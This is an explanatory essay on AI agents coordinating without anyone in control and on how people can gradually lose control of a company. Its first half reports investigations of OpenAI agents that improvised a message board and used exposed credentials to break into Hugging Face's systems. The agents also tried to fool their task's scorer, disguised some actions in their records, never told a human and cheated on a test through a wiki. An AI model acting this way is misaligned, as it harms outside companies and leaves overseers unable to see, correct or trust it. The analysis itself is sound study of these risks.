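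Erasing the board had removed what earlier agents had written but not the tendency to look for other agents, which OpenAI traces to training. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent couldn't open a file it needed. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI believes that models trained to work together through an official messaging tool generalised that behaviour to channels they made themselves.

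Training then reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI had not intended agents to share, rose sharply. Training seems to have instilled a way of working in the model's weights, not just a set of facts. Deleting files or replacing servers would not remove this habit, because every new instance starts with it.

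### Notes that outlived their authors

About ten hours after the founder's first note, a second agent with the same task found the board. It called itself PHASEONE[big], in the partly redacted form METR uses, and had much more of its budget left than the founder. The founder decided to hand over its work and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent read the file and reasoned that it didn't need to repeat an inspection the founder had already done.

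These agents forgot what they knew when their runs ended, as the objector expects, but that mattered little once they had written it down. The board also preserved what agents forgot during a run. Their computing environments sometimes reset, which wiped the most recent part of an agent's memory but left its messages on the board. METR found an agent reasoning about messages it didn't remember sending.

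Records could also pass from one model to another. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found tools and key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The two groups did not need to communicate directly. This happened after the period METR studied, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence for it.

### Orders, vetoes and signatures

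The successor soon became one of the board's main organisers. It split the work of fooling the scorer into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, starting closer to 20% and falling to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became more active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it. With such a small sample, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

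This group had a leading organiser but no single supervisor. The organiser gave only one in ten assignments, and other agents took the lead when the attack on Hugging Face began. Stopping the successor on 9 July would probably have slowed the search for a trick but not ended it, because the agents that received its assignments shared that goal.

The agents made up rules as they went along. Some shared items had an owner, and agents could call for a "hold" or a "veto". One team put a piece of software in the store and made one agent its owner. The software disappeared and the owner stopped replying. A teammate had a spare copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the software. When the owner returned, it thanked its teammate for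 taking over.

Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent announced a riskier plan, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for replies. Nobody replied, so it went ahead. Like the two generals, it couldn't tell whether the others agreed or hadn't heard. Agents sometimes ignored holds, duplicated each other's work and overwrote shared files. One accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off something it hadn't intended.

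After that, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had signed 429 messages. At least one agent considered checking a signature, then acted on the message without doing so. No agent ever posted in the first mailbox, and mailboxes spread only after another agent came up with the idea again. These developments took about four days.

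### Giving up a task for the group

Some of the projects needed experiments that could make the agent running them fail. For example, agents stopped running once they submitted an answer, so they couldn't watch the scorer at work. Some left programs behind to report to the board on what the scorer did. Such a program could interfere with the scoring and make its author fail, and the author would never see the results. According to METR, the successor often appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

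The agents responded differently to this choice between their own success and the group's. Several volunteered, and one agreed to end its run early although it had a very large budget left. But it believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing its flag too soon. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first thought of leaving programs behind deleted its own programs minutes before submitting, because the likely benefit didn't seem worth the risk to its task.

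The agents appear to have given some weight to each other's success, and to have helped most readily when they thought they had little to lose. This was a weaker motive than a single shared goal, but it produced enough volunteers, and their tests let the group learn in a way that no agent could alone. One volunteer tried to force a reset of its computing environment and was not heard from again. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

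### How the attack spread

On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of AI agents attempting similar tasks. The next day another agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents then left their other projects to join in.

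METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 agents joined the attack altogether. OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Different agents made the discoveries this required, and once one agent posted a discovery, all the others could use it.

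METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' records in private data | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
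| To carry out an assignment or take a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the software that their task targeted | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the differences are large. Almost all the agents sought information about the scorer, while only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and a fifth mentioned helping others. The obstacle they shared explains the rush to Hugging Face better than obedience or loyalty does.

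Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked for consent on the board. It dropped the idea after an agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person. These were exceptions. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, on the grounds that its task was impossible and that its peers, as it had learned from the board, were doing the same.

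No agent told a human, though METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, each with a 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that all would stay silent would have been about one in 170,000. Either each agent was even less likely than that to speak up, or their shared training led nearly all of them to the same choice. In either case, a manager could not have relied on the large number of agents to produce a whistleblower.

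But their silence doesn't show that they were hiding from people. Some agents saw no obvious way to report anything, and none looked for one. METR found that agents often planned how to get past automated checks but rarely how to escape human notice. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agent had disguised in the record. All the cases METR detected were small tests, and the agents wanted the technique in order to fool the scorer.

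OpenAI knew much less than its agents about what they were doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to agents using the store as a message board. They decided the test could continue. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise that the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, the company connected them with the break-in.

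### What the group failed to do

By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They had gone into Hugging Face's systems largely to look for clues about the scorer, and their interest faded partly because they found nothing useful. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". The break-in did succeed, but METR's evidence doesn't support the claim that the agents achieved the aim behind it. They had great influence over two companies' computers but fell short of control in the full sense, because they didn't get the outcome they wanted.

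It is also unclear how much the coordination helped. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, such as building solvable substitutes for many of the target programs. But METR ran no experiments comparing the group with single agents, and it couldn't determine how much the coordination advanced the agents' aims or distracted them. Some of the shared research was poor. Agents repeatedly tried to predict when their computing environments would reset, and they claimed to find patterns based on very little evidence. One persuaded others to speed up their plans ahead of a predicted wave of resets, which never came.

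At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but it doesn't know which. Activity on the board fell sharply. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, several of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and some decided to wait. Others went back to working on OpenAI's store and gained administrator access to it that day.

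The group slowed down when its members stopped running, but fixing one weakness at a time had done little to hinder it. OpenAI had closed the routes that agents used in June, and new agents found others within days. There is little evidence about how the group would have responded to a determined effort to stop it, because OpenAI didn't yet know there was a group to stop.

### One model, investigated with the help of another

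About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to work together in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the board. METR could not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

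An objector can fairly reply that instances confer when their developer has taught them to, and that others may not. This limits what the incident proves about AI workers in general. The objection helps the manufacturer less, because developers have commercial reasons to teach their models to collaborate and will probably keep doing so. The remaining 5% of the agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, though here it ran without its usual cyber filters.

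Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. If it launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 participants made up at most 6%. METR's transcripts cover only agents that interacted with the board, so they can't show what the rest would have done if they had found it. The figure of over 90% also describes only agents that had already spent hours there, not typical agents. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when it allowed them to reason for longer. An agent in a ten-minute purchasing session has far less time to explore.

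OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and found that the models' tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. If it holds up, an ordinary customer's agents would be much less likely to attack anyone, but it doesn't show how often they would pool information in ways that look harmless.

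The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly 400,000 dollars.

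Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. METR caught it making mistakes and often adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators worried that it had overstated how impressive the coordination was, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The manufacturer's managers would have the same problem if they asked one AI worker to go through the records of a million others.

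The counts of agents and messages depend much less on this analysis than other findings do. They are fairly reliable, because METR picked 100 messages at random and found the probable author of nearly all of them in its transcripts. Its account of why the agents acted as they did and how well they worked together is more open to doubt.

### Answers on a forgotten wiki

OpenAI's agents had also pooled information during a much more ordinary task than a hacking test. In September 2026, four researchers published collusion.wiki, an analysis of about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites. Most were on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received only 20 other edits in the past decade.

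The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI because of the names the agents gave themselves, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and the internet addresses they used. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The numbers and the timeline still come only from the researchers, who had the posts but not the agents' private reasoning.

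The agents had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking up facts on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and a long break after it, but only about a minute for each later question, and it didn't know what those questions would be. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so another instance often had the knowledge an agent needed. Together the agents had distributed knowledge of the whole test, and the wiki let them pool it.

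According to collusion.wiki, agents began posting useful links on 24 May. On 16 June they started asking each other for answers in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They used more than 3,700 different names. The posts stopped almost completely on 22 June, the day after OpenAI employees appear to have first visited the site, and the researchers think the company probably stepped in. The researchers also believe these agents were different from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

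The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the episode proves the underlying task can be completely harmless. The episode matters to the manufacturer mainly for this reason, since looking up figures against a deadline is much closer to purchasing than breaking into software is. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which a purchasing session doesn't have, but it does have deadlines and orders that are hard to complete, and other sessions may well have information that would help.

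Mowshowitz also thinks the wiki explains why the agents in July began their messages with "zz". A wiki administrator had been deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and one agent gave a backup page a name starting with "ZZZ" to make it last longer. If the July agents picked up the habit from there through training, that would be a remarkable example of memory in the weights. But METR's simpler explanation is that the tool the July agents used listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so a name starting with "zz" appeared at the top.

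OpenAI didn't mention the wiki in its August report, and METR's report didn't cover it either. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI explained that it had considered the incident similar to misbehaviour it had described in earlier safety reports (The Indian Express, *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times*, 2026).

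The wiki and the July board are not fully independent evidence, because both involved OpenAI's agents within a few weeks of each other, when the company's training was rewarding improvised communication. METR notes that people have reported similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. A close study of one of those boards would better show how general the behaviour is than more posts from OpenAI's agents.

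## How people can lose control when no AI gains it

Even if the objector is right that the manufacturer's AI workers have no common goal, leave each other no messages and obey every order, the managers might still be unable to run the company. Showing that no AI is in control doesn't show that people are. Economists have long known that a system can work without anyone controlling it, though they usually see this as a benefit.

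### An order that nobody directs

Friedrich Hayek joined the debate over whether a central authority could plan a whole economy with *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which he argued that no planner could have the necessary knowledge. Much of what matters in business is knowledge of particular times and places, such as which steamer is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and it changes from day to day. They can't pass it to a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter to the decision.

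Hayek thought prices solved the problem. If one of the world's sources of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive. Its users then use less or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive too, and the effects spread through the economy. Hardly anyone involved knows what happened to the tin. They only need to know how much harder it is to get than other things, which they can judge from its price. Hayek called this a marvel, though he conceded that the adjustments are never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid.

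As in Hayek's market, the manufacturer's total spending on bearings, repairs and overtime results from thousands of decisions, each based on a little local knowledge, and nobody knows everything behind the total. Hayek's point about statistics also applies to the managers, because their monthly figure for spending on parts combines two makes of bearing that fail at different rates.

But AI workers may have nothing like a price to guide them. A purchasing session sees what a bearing costs to buy, but not the repairs and overtime it leads to. The company could supply the missing signal by charging these costs to the purchasing budget. The new make saves 40,000 dollars but causes 150,000 dollars of stoppages and overtime, so it would then appear 110,000 dollars more expensive than the old one. A purchasing session could switch back to the old make without knowing anything about pumps. Without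 such a charge, the sessions can go on buying the wrong bearing for years.

An order isn't harmful just because nobody directs it. Hayek believed that central direction would usually do worse, and an owner who wants a profitable factory and gets one has little reason to mind that nobody oversaw every purchase. In Hayek's market, however, the people with local knowledge use it for their own ends, and they are also the people the system is supposed to serve. Once AI workers have the local knowledge and make the decisions, the system needs some other connection to what people want.

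### How an organisation forgets its own work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI trying to seize power. They think these systems have served people fairly well partly because the systems depended on human labour and thought, and that this protection will weaken as AI replaces both. Most of the paper concerns wages, culture and politics, but part of the mechanism concerns knowledge and can operate inside a single company.

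The loss of control begins when work moves from people to AI. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that hand more decisions to AI.

People then stop learning how to do the work. This can start before AI is able to do the job, a form that Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose learning to buy industrial parts costs a trainee 30,000 dollars in lost wages and then raises her pay by 10,000 dollars a year. Over ten years she gains 70,000 dollars. If she thinks AI will take the job after two years, she expects to lose 10,000 dollars, so she trains for something else. When enough trainees do the same, companies run short of buyers and have more reason to adopt AI, even if the original forecast was unsound.

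As fewer people know how to do the work, checking it also comes to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and they point out that even a formal review of AI decisions may depend on more AI. METR's investigators already relied on a model for most of their analysis of the July attack.

Taking the work back becomes expensive at this point, because the company would have to hire, train and pay people while competitors kept using cheaper AI labour. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that society as a whole could reach an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

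None of this requires the AI workers to disobey, remember anything or know about each other. They gain real authority over many small decisions, but no agent has to use it for its own ends.

Other writers describe the loss more broadly. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people may lose skills such as critical thinking, decision-making and even social care once it no longer makes sense to rely on humans for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests that it could start while people still have their jobs, because teams of humans and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone yet produce work that reflects human values less well. But the paper adds that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem, so a manager who takes good advice about bearings hasn't lost anything.

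Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives, and their argument depends on each of its steps. They have good reasons to expect companies to hand over work to AI. Their claim that the result would be irreversible is much harder to support, partly because nothing like it has happened yet. Researchers can already test their claim about skills.

### What happens to people's skills

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

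The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The drop is about 60 patients per thousand, with a statistical uncertainty range of 16 to 105. The study was not randomised, so different patients or a change of season might explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

Randomised experiments avoid that weakness, but they are short and use simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. A little over half had an AI assistant that would give them a solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent.

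*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares experiments of this kind, reports an average harm of about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who had AI would score below about two thirds of those who didn't. Most of the harm was among participants who asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who didn't, and were not significantly faster.

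Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who used the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. But participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may have preferred explanations. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm when people who had used AI to diagnose a problem answered follow-up questions without it. Those with less education did slightly better than similar people who had never had the assistant. The questions came straight after the task, so this result is weak evidence about lasting skill.

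Together, the experiments suggest that people lose some of their skills if they only collect answers, but not if they keep doing the thinking themselves. Delegating a whole job to an AI worker is closer to collecting answers.

A loss of skill can also be hard to notice. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help, and varied how much each request cost. People asked more often when requests cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and forecasts based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. A company that judges its human checkers by what they achieve with AI would likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

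These studies probably capture only a small part of what would happen at the manufacturer. Its managers never knew how to buy bearings, and its buyers left. A company can lose a skill at once by dismissing everyone who has it, even if none of them forgets it. The experiments are more relevant to the employees who stay to supervise the AI.

### The manufacturer after five years

By the end of the fifth year, the manufacturer's AI workers have run five million sessions, and the manufacturer has dismissed all twelve of its buyers, who each cost 80,000 dollars a year. Suppose a new buyer needs six months to learn the job, an outside expert charges 100 dollars an hour, and a stopped factory loses 50,000 dollars per working day. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how widely the costs of regaining control can vary.

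| What the managers want | How they could do it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| To learn whether the new bearings were a mistake | An expert compares the order history, repair log and ledger for a week | 4,000 dollars |
| To learn how often orders look unreasonable | An expert spends 15 minutes on each of 400 randomly chosen orders | 10,000 dollars |
| To have a person read every session's records | Experts spend five minutes on each session | 42 million dollars |
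| To go back to the old bearings | One instruction to the purchasing sessions | 40,000 dollars a year in higher prices |
| To change to another developer's model | An expert compares the two models' orders for three months | 52,000 dollars, plus fees for the second model |
| To return purchasing to people | Twelve new buyers train for six months while the AI carries on | 480,000 dollars, then 960,000 a year |
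| To switch off AI purchasing tomorrow | The factory stops after a week and waits for the new buyers | 6.25 million dollars, plus their wages |

The managers can still do most of what they want, which partly supports the objection. AI workers with no common goal have no reason to hide the repair log or find excuses to keep the new bearings. They will follow the instruction to change back and keep placing orders while their human replacements train. The company can also end any session that works badly and start another.

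Finding the mistake is harder than correcting it. The expert who checks 400 orders can estimate the share of unreasonable ones to within about five percentage points, but the order for the new bearings will probably look fine. The mistake is visible only when someone compares the order with the repair log, and the 4,000-dollar review happens only if somebody suspects the bearings. A good buyer might have suspected them after talking to a mechanic.

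AI can partly make up for this. Every month, the managers could give the order history, repair log and ledger to an instance of another developer's model and ask which parts cost more than they save. They could do this without suspecting anything, and a person could check the few cases it found against the original records. Few companies that relied on human clerks could have afforded such a search. The search can't recover the reasons for a decision, though, if the company has deleted the session's working text.

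They could also have kept two of the twelve buyers, at a cost of 160,000 dollars a year. The buyers would pay for themselves by preventing two mistakes a year as large as the bearings, each worth 110,000 dollars. They would be less valuable purely as insurance against a sudden shutdown. If they could keep half the factory running, they would save about 3.1 million dollars, but their wages over five years come to 800,000 dollars, so the chance of a shutdown in that time would have to be more than about one in four. A manager who has never seen such a mistake or a shutdown may well let the buyers go, especially if a competitor already has.

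The two buyers would also need to stay in practice. If they spend five years approving orders that AI has prepared, they may become like the participants who asked only for solutions. The company could have them place some orders entirely without AI and compare the results with what the AI would have done.

### The critics and the replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, grants that competition could take power from most people without any AI seeking it. But the critic thinks the convincing versions of this story either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't want what people want, or end with a small group of humans in charge. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

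Several of the critic's arguments concern knowledge. If AI is aligned, leaders can ask truthful AI advisers where events are heading, and the leaders will have every reason to act on bad news. A gradual process also gives people time to study the problem as it appears, with much better AI to help them. Handing decisions to an aligned AI that is wiser than its owners could increase the owners' effective control over events.

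Kulveit answered that the mechanism can work even if an AI is aligned in the ordinary sense of doing roughly what its developer wants. An institution's AI may serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who will end up rubber-stamping its decisions. His example was Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the King's name although the King has hardly any say over it. The critic asked why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose power through quiet drift, since Charles I fought to keep his and was beheaded.

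Because of that history, the King is a poor example of losing power without noticing, but a better example of how hard power is to regain. A co-author also doubted that truthful advisers would be enough, since political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. The critic partly agreed, saying that advisers would probably warn people that they were about to die, but might not warn them clearly enough that they were heading for a much worse future than they could have had.

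Truthful advice can also fail people when the adviser lacks information. The manufacturer's reporting sessions told the managers the truth about spending on parts, but those sessions had never seen the repair log. An adviser with access to everything could have warned the managers, but compartmentalisation rules out such an adviser. So scattering knowledge to stop any AI from gaining control can make it harder for people to keep control. The company can reduce this conflict by giving the complete records to people, or to an AI that can read them but can't place orders.

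Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for containing only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that real societies also resist, organise and fight over new technologies, so events may branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. He also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives.

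Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to become helpless without protesting. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but answer mainly that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. They also say that people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, although they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Protest may still fail. A strike could force the manufacturer to switch off its purchasing system, but the strikers would still need somebody who could order bearings. People have a better chance of reversing the change if they object while some of the old buyers are still around.

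### Costly correction and impossible correction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. They must have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. The manufacturer's managers may meet the first condition on a bad day, but they don't meet the second. They could take even the most drastic step in the table, and they can avoid most of the harm it would cause by keeping the AI running while they train buyers.

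This would be harder for a whole economy. One manufacturer can hire buyers and experts because other companies still employ them and somebody still teaches the trade. If every company had dismissed its buyers and every college had stopped teaching the trade, there would be nobody to hire, and learning the job could take years instead of six months. It would still be possible, because people once worked out how to buy parts without AI and could do so again using old records and trial and error.

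Competition could stop companies from switching back to human buyers. A company that pays 960,000 dollars a year for them may go bankrupt if its rivals don't, so each might be afraid to go first even if all of them want to switch. This is probably the strongest argument for calling the loss "effectively irreversible" when no AI resists. But a law that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage within one country, and an international agreement could do so more widely. Such agreements are hard to reach and some fail, so correction is uncertain as well as expensive.

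People cannot correct a system if they cannot survive without it while they replace it and cannot keep it running in the meantime. A country with three weeks' food in its shops cannot switch off the AI that supplies them and spend two years training people to do the work. It can train them first, provided the AI keeps delivering food until they are ready. AI workers with no goal of their own would have no reason to stop. If they did stop, or worked against the people training to replace them, the country would be facing the kind of agent the objector says does not exist.
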